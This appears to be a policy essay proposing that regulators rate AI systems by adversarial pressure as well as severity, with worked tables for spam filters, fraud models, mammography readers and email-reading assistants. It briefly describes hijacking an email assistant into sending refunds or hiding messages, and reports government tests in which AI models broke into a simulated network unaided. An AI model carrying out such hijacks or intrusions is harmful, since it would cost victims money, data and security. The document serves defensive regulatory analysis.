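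Attackers are often strong on some attributes and weak on others. Zhang's examples include a radicalised microbiologist who works alone for months with a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and a gang of five criminals with at least $50,000 and no more than a week. Both could be called "moderately capable", but the microbiologist would mainly want an AI model's help with planning, while the gang would want information about its target. A developer should therefore test for different things in each case.

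AI companies are rarely this specific. Zhang compared the safety policies of 12 developers in April 2026. Magic's policy described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe any attacker.

The tiers can combine in 12,500 ways, which may suit a developer planning a test but is far too many for a regulator sorting products. They also describe what attackers can do, but not how many there are or what they want.

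*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) comes closer to those questions. It sets out three stages for judging whether people will use an AI system for a particular harmful purpose. Researchers ask whether the system could serve that purpose at all (plausibility), how well it would do so (performance), and whether people actually use it that way (observed use). The performance stage includes cost and any advantage over existing methods, since criminals have little reason to adopt a tool that doesn't help them. Evidence of actual use comes from companies' monitoring, outside investigations and incident databases, though people who misuse a system usually try to hide it.

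Goldstein and Sastry had the misuse of general-purpose systems in mind, but their stages also apply to attempts to make a system fail. For a spam filter, the questions are whether anyone can get a message past it, how cheaply and reliably they can do so, and how many people are trying. Goldstein and Sastry warn that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are "difficult to ascertain". A regulator would therefore do better to ask mostly about the system and its surroundings, which are easier to check.

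### Five questions for a regulator

Five questions cover most of what made attacks common or rare in spam filtering, payment fraud, content moderation and language models:

- Does an attacker clearly gain from a success?
- Can strangers reach the system?
- Is another try cheap?
- Does the attacker soon see the result?
- Can the attacker repeat a success?

The questions about access and cost largely overlap with the Common Criteria points. The question about gain comes from the spammer's side of the 2004 game. The question about feedback comes from Lowd and Meek's test account, and the question about repetition comes from the hotel assistant.

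One way to turn the answers into a rating is to give each "yes" one point. A total of 0 or 1 means low pressure, 2 or 3 means medium, and 4 or 5 means high. If an attacker has nothing clear to gain, the rating is low whatever the other answers are, which keeps the bird app out of the higher groups. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and a company with good records of actual attacks should rely on those records instead.

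The table illustrates how the rule might work for six systems. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Clear gain | Strangers can reach it | Cheap to retry | Quick feedback | Repeatable | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email spam filter** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High (5) |
| **Card-fraud model** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | High (4) |
| **Credit scoring** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Medium (3) |
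| **Mammography reader** | No | No | No | No | No | Low (0) |
| **Moderation classifier** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High (5) |
| **Assistant that reads email and acts** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | High (4) |

A card fraudster may lose a stolen card with each failed attempt, so retrying carries some risk. A hijacker who makes the email assistant send a refund will see the money arrive, but one who makes it hide a message may never know whether the attack worked. Changing the answer in either case would still leave that system with a high rating.

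Credit scoring is harder to rate. The table's answers assume an honest applicant, but a gang with hundreds of stolen identities could retry easily and reuse whatever worked, which would raise the adversarial pressure score from 3 to 5. A regulator would have to specify which attacker to assume, as with the car ratings that Breier and Hou examined.

Nobody has an obvious reason to make an AI misread a stranger's mammogram. Ransomware gangs attack hospitals, but they want to lock the computers rather than fool the AI.

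The moderation classifier's rating should also account for false reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes TikTok trolls who filed such reports against creators from minority groups. The more often people reported a creator, the more severe the penalties became, even if the creator won their appeals.

### Severity of the same six systems

The next table rates severity on its own scale, where low means an annoyance or a loss most people can absorb, medium means a lasting setback, and high means death or lasting injury. Each rating is for a typical serious failure, whatever caused it.

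| | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Email spam filter** | Low | Usually an unwanted message, occasionally a costly fake invoice |
| **Card-fraud model** | Low | Usually a small loss, which banks almost always refund |
| **Credit scoring** | Medium | A refused loan or tenancy |
| **Mammography reader** | High | A missed cancer |
| **Moderation classifier** | Medium | Anything from a wrongly removed joke to a terrorist video |
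| **Assistant that reads email and acts** | Medium | Stolen money or leaked private data, depending on what it can do |

The last two ratings cover a wide range of products. An assistant that can only draft replies does much less damage than one that can make bank transfers, so a regulator should rate each product as sold instead of the whole category.

Six hand-picked systems aren't enough evidence that systems capable of more severe harm face less adversarial pressure, though the two tables seem to suggest it. A model that could help someone attack a power grid, for instance, would rate high on both scales.

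### What each rating would decide

Severity would determine how much failure is tolerable. An email provider can accept a filter that misses one spam message in 100, while a screening programme would want far stronger evidence before accepting one extra missed cancer in 1,000 women. Severity would also be one factor in whether an outside body should check the maker's tests.

Pressure would determine what kind of test to run, how often to repeat it and how quickly to fix what it finds. A regulator might set the duties like this:

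| Pressure | Test | Repeat | Fix a serious weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Static test on representative data | After every major change | As quickly as the severity demands |
| **Medium** | Static and adaptive tests | Every year | Within a month |
| **High** | Adaptive test, plus samples of recent attacks | At least every month | Within days |

A little arithmetic shows why the frequency of tests should depend on more than severity. Suppose a new weakness appears every *m* days, the maker tests the system every *T* days, and a repair takes *r* days. On average, a weakness appears halfway between two tests. If every test finds the current weakness and *T* is well below *m*, then

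share of time with an open weakness ≈ (*T*/2 + *r*) / *m*.

If spammers find a new trick every 40 days, and the spam filter's maker tests it every week and needs two days for repairs, the filter has an unfixed weakness about 14% of the time. With a yearly test, it would almost always have one. Suppose a hospital changes its scanner software every three years, tests its mammography AI once a year and needs the same two days for repairs. The AI would have an unfixed fault about 17% of the time. A yearly test therefore protects the mammography AI about as well as a weekly test protects the spam filter.

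The same share of time is much more serious for the hospital, because women could miss treatment. But the hospital knows when the software will change, so it can test the AI immediately afterwards instead of every week. The email provider gets no warning of a new trick, so it has to keep looking. A regulator who set the schedule by severity alone might require constant tests of the mammography AI and a single test of the spam filter.

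### Whether raters would agree

Nobody has yet checked whether independent raters would answer the five questions the same way. Zhang doesn't report such a test for the six attributes either, but cites disagreement among raters in finance as a warning. Scores from six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71. About 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies measured different things. A common list of questions would remove that source of disagreement, though raters could still answer them differently.

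Some evidence about labelling AI incidents is more encouraging. In *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 2,285 incidents by features such as risk level and intent. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a language model had suggested labels beforehand, which may have made the experts more likely to agree. They were also describing past events, whereas a regulator would have to predict attacks on a new product.

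Makers may be tempted to give themselves a low rating. Goldstein and Sastry note that employees who believe their company wants to release a product may play down its risks, and they discuss having an outside body oversee the testing. An auditor could check most of the five answers quite easily. Whether strangers can email an assistant is a matter of fact, and a bank can show how many fraud attempts it recorded last month.

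Researchers could test such a system fairly cheaply. Two teams could independently rate the same 100 products, and researchers could then compare the ratings with the attacks recorded over the following year. If the teams often disagreed, or the products rated high attracted no more attacks than the rest, a regulator shouldn't base duties on the rating.

### What incident records show

Records of past incidents could help show how severity and pressure are related. RiskNet contains 54,386 incidents from news reports, each labeled with its risk level under the EU AI Act and whether someone caused the harm intentionally. Zhang and colleagues show the distribution of each label separately but don't publish a table that combines them, so readers can't tell from the paper whether intentional incidents are more common at one risk level than another.

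Readers would need to treat even a combined table with caution. On test cases, the model that labelled the full collection chose the right risk level 54% of the time and the right intent 78%. If the errors were independent, both labels would be correct for about 42% of incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Repository also uses a language model to label incidents reported in the AI Incident Database. About half are intentional, and 31% would fall into the AI Act's two strictest classes. These totals don't show how much the labels overlap, since anywhere from none to all of the incidents in those classes could be intentional. The project's written summary doesn't give the overlap, but a researcher could work it out by filtering the interactive chart by both labels. The share of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, according to the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*.

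Intent is also a poor substitute for adversarial pressure. The most common purpose of the AI systems in these incidents is to generate deepfake videos. Someone who makes a deepfake with a tool built for that purpose intends harm, but isn't trying to make the tool fail.

Hoffmann's categories are more useful because they separate these cases. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 89 involved AI failures. Most of the attacks in the database were experiments that harmed nobody. The study doesn't compare harm severity across the six categories.

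These records leave out most of the attacks on spam filters and fraud models, so they don't show that attackers are a minor problem. Hoffmann notes that the database depends on journalists and favours stories that attract attention. The database had collected just over 1,200 incidents in about five years, while British banks record millions of remote purchase frauds a year.

The study better supports the claim that different causes need different remedies. Hoffmann explains that security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about a working system used in the wrong setting, and that performance tests can reduce AI failures but don't make human supervisors more alert. Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm was only weakly related to a model's capabilities, since many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. This is a reason not to use capability in place of either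 rating.

### If AI makes attacks cheap

AI may soon make attacks so easy that every system faces high pressure. Every product would then get the same rating on a second scale, and a regulator could simply require adaptive tests for everything.

Recent tests partly support this objection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

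The test conditions favoured the attacker. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A criminal using the public version would face refusals, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

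Safeguards on commercial models may only delay attackers. An earlier analysis by the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. But the institute cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

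Cheaper attacks will affect some systems more than others. An attack makes financial sense if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. A break-in with a 10% chance of bringing in $2,000 has an expected value of $200, so it would not be worth paying a team of experts $20,000 to attempt it, but it would be worth spending $50 on computing. The pressure would therefore increase most on systems that offer a modest gain and have relied on attacks being expensive. Spam filters already face very cheap attacks, so the pressure on them has less room to increase.

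The mammography AI shows how easily a low rating can become high. If breaking into hospitals became easy, strangers could reach the images, retry failed attacks, see the results and repeat a successful method elsewhere. Only the lack of a clear gain would keep the rating low. If a gang then found a way to profit, perhaps by threatening to corrupt results unless the hospital paid, the rating would jump to high. A hospital should protect its network even while the pressure is low, because the possible harm is severe. Regulators would also have to review ratings often, and once a year may be too slow if open-weight models can catch up in four to seven months.

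Companies can use the same AI models to test their own defences. If an attack costs $50, a company could run one every month for $600 a year in computing, plus staff time to check the results and fix the weaknesses. Attacks on a fraud model or a spam filter may cost more or less than attacks on a network, but automation should make adaptive testing more affordable for small companies.

### The burden on makers of low-stakes tools

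A second scale would still create work for companies whose products do little harm. The rating itself should take only a few hours, and most makers of games or photo apps would have nothing more to do. Any further work would fall mainly on companies whose systems do little harm but face high adversarial pressure, such as makers of spam filters.

Suppose a small company sells a spam filter with 10,000 users, and one engineer spends two days a month testing it against new tricks. That takes 192 hours a year. If the filter fell behind and each user spent one extra minute a day deleting spam, users would lose about 167 hours a day in total. The tests would save more time than they took if they prevented two such days a year.

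The company pays for those tests, while its customers get most of the benefit. Since customers often can't tell which filters are out of date, a regulator could require makers of low-severity systems to tell business customers when they last ran an adaptive test and what share of recent attacks the system caught. This would burden makers much less than the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do. Makers should give customers this information privately, because a public list would show spammers which filters to attack first.
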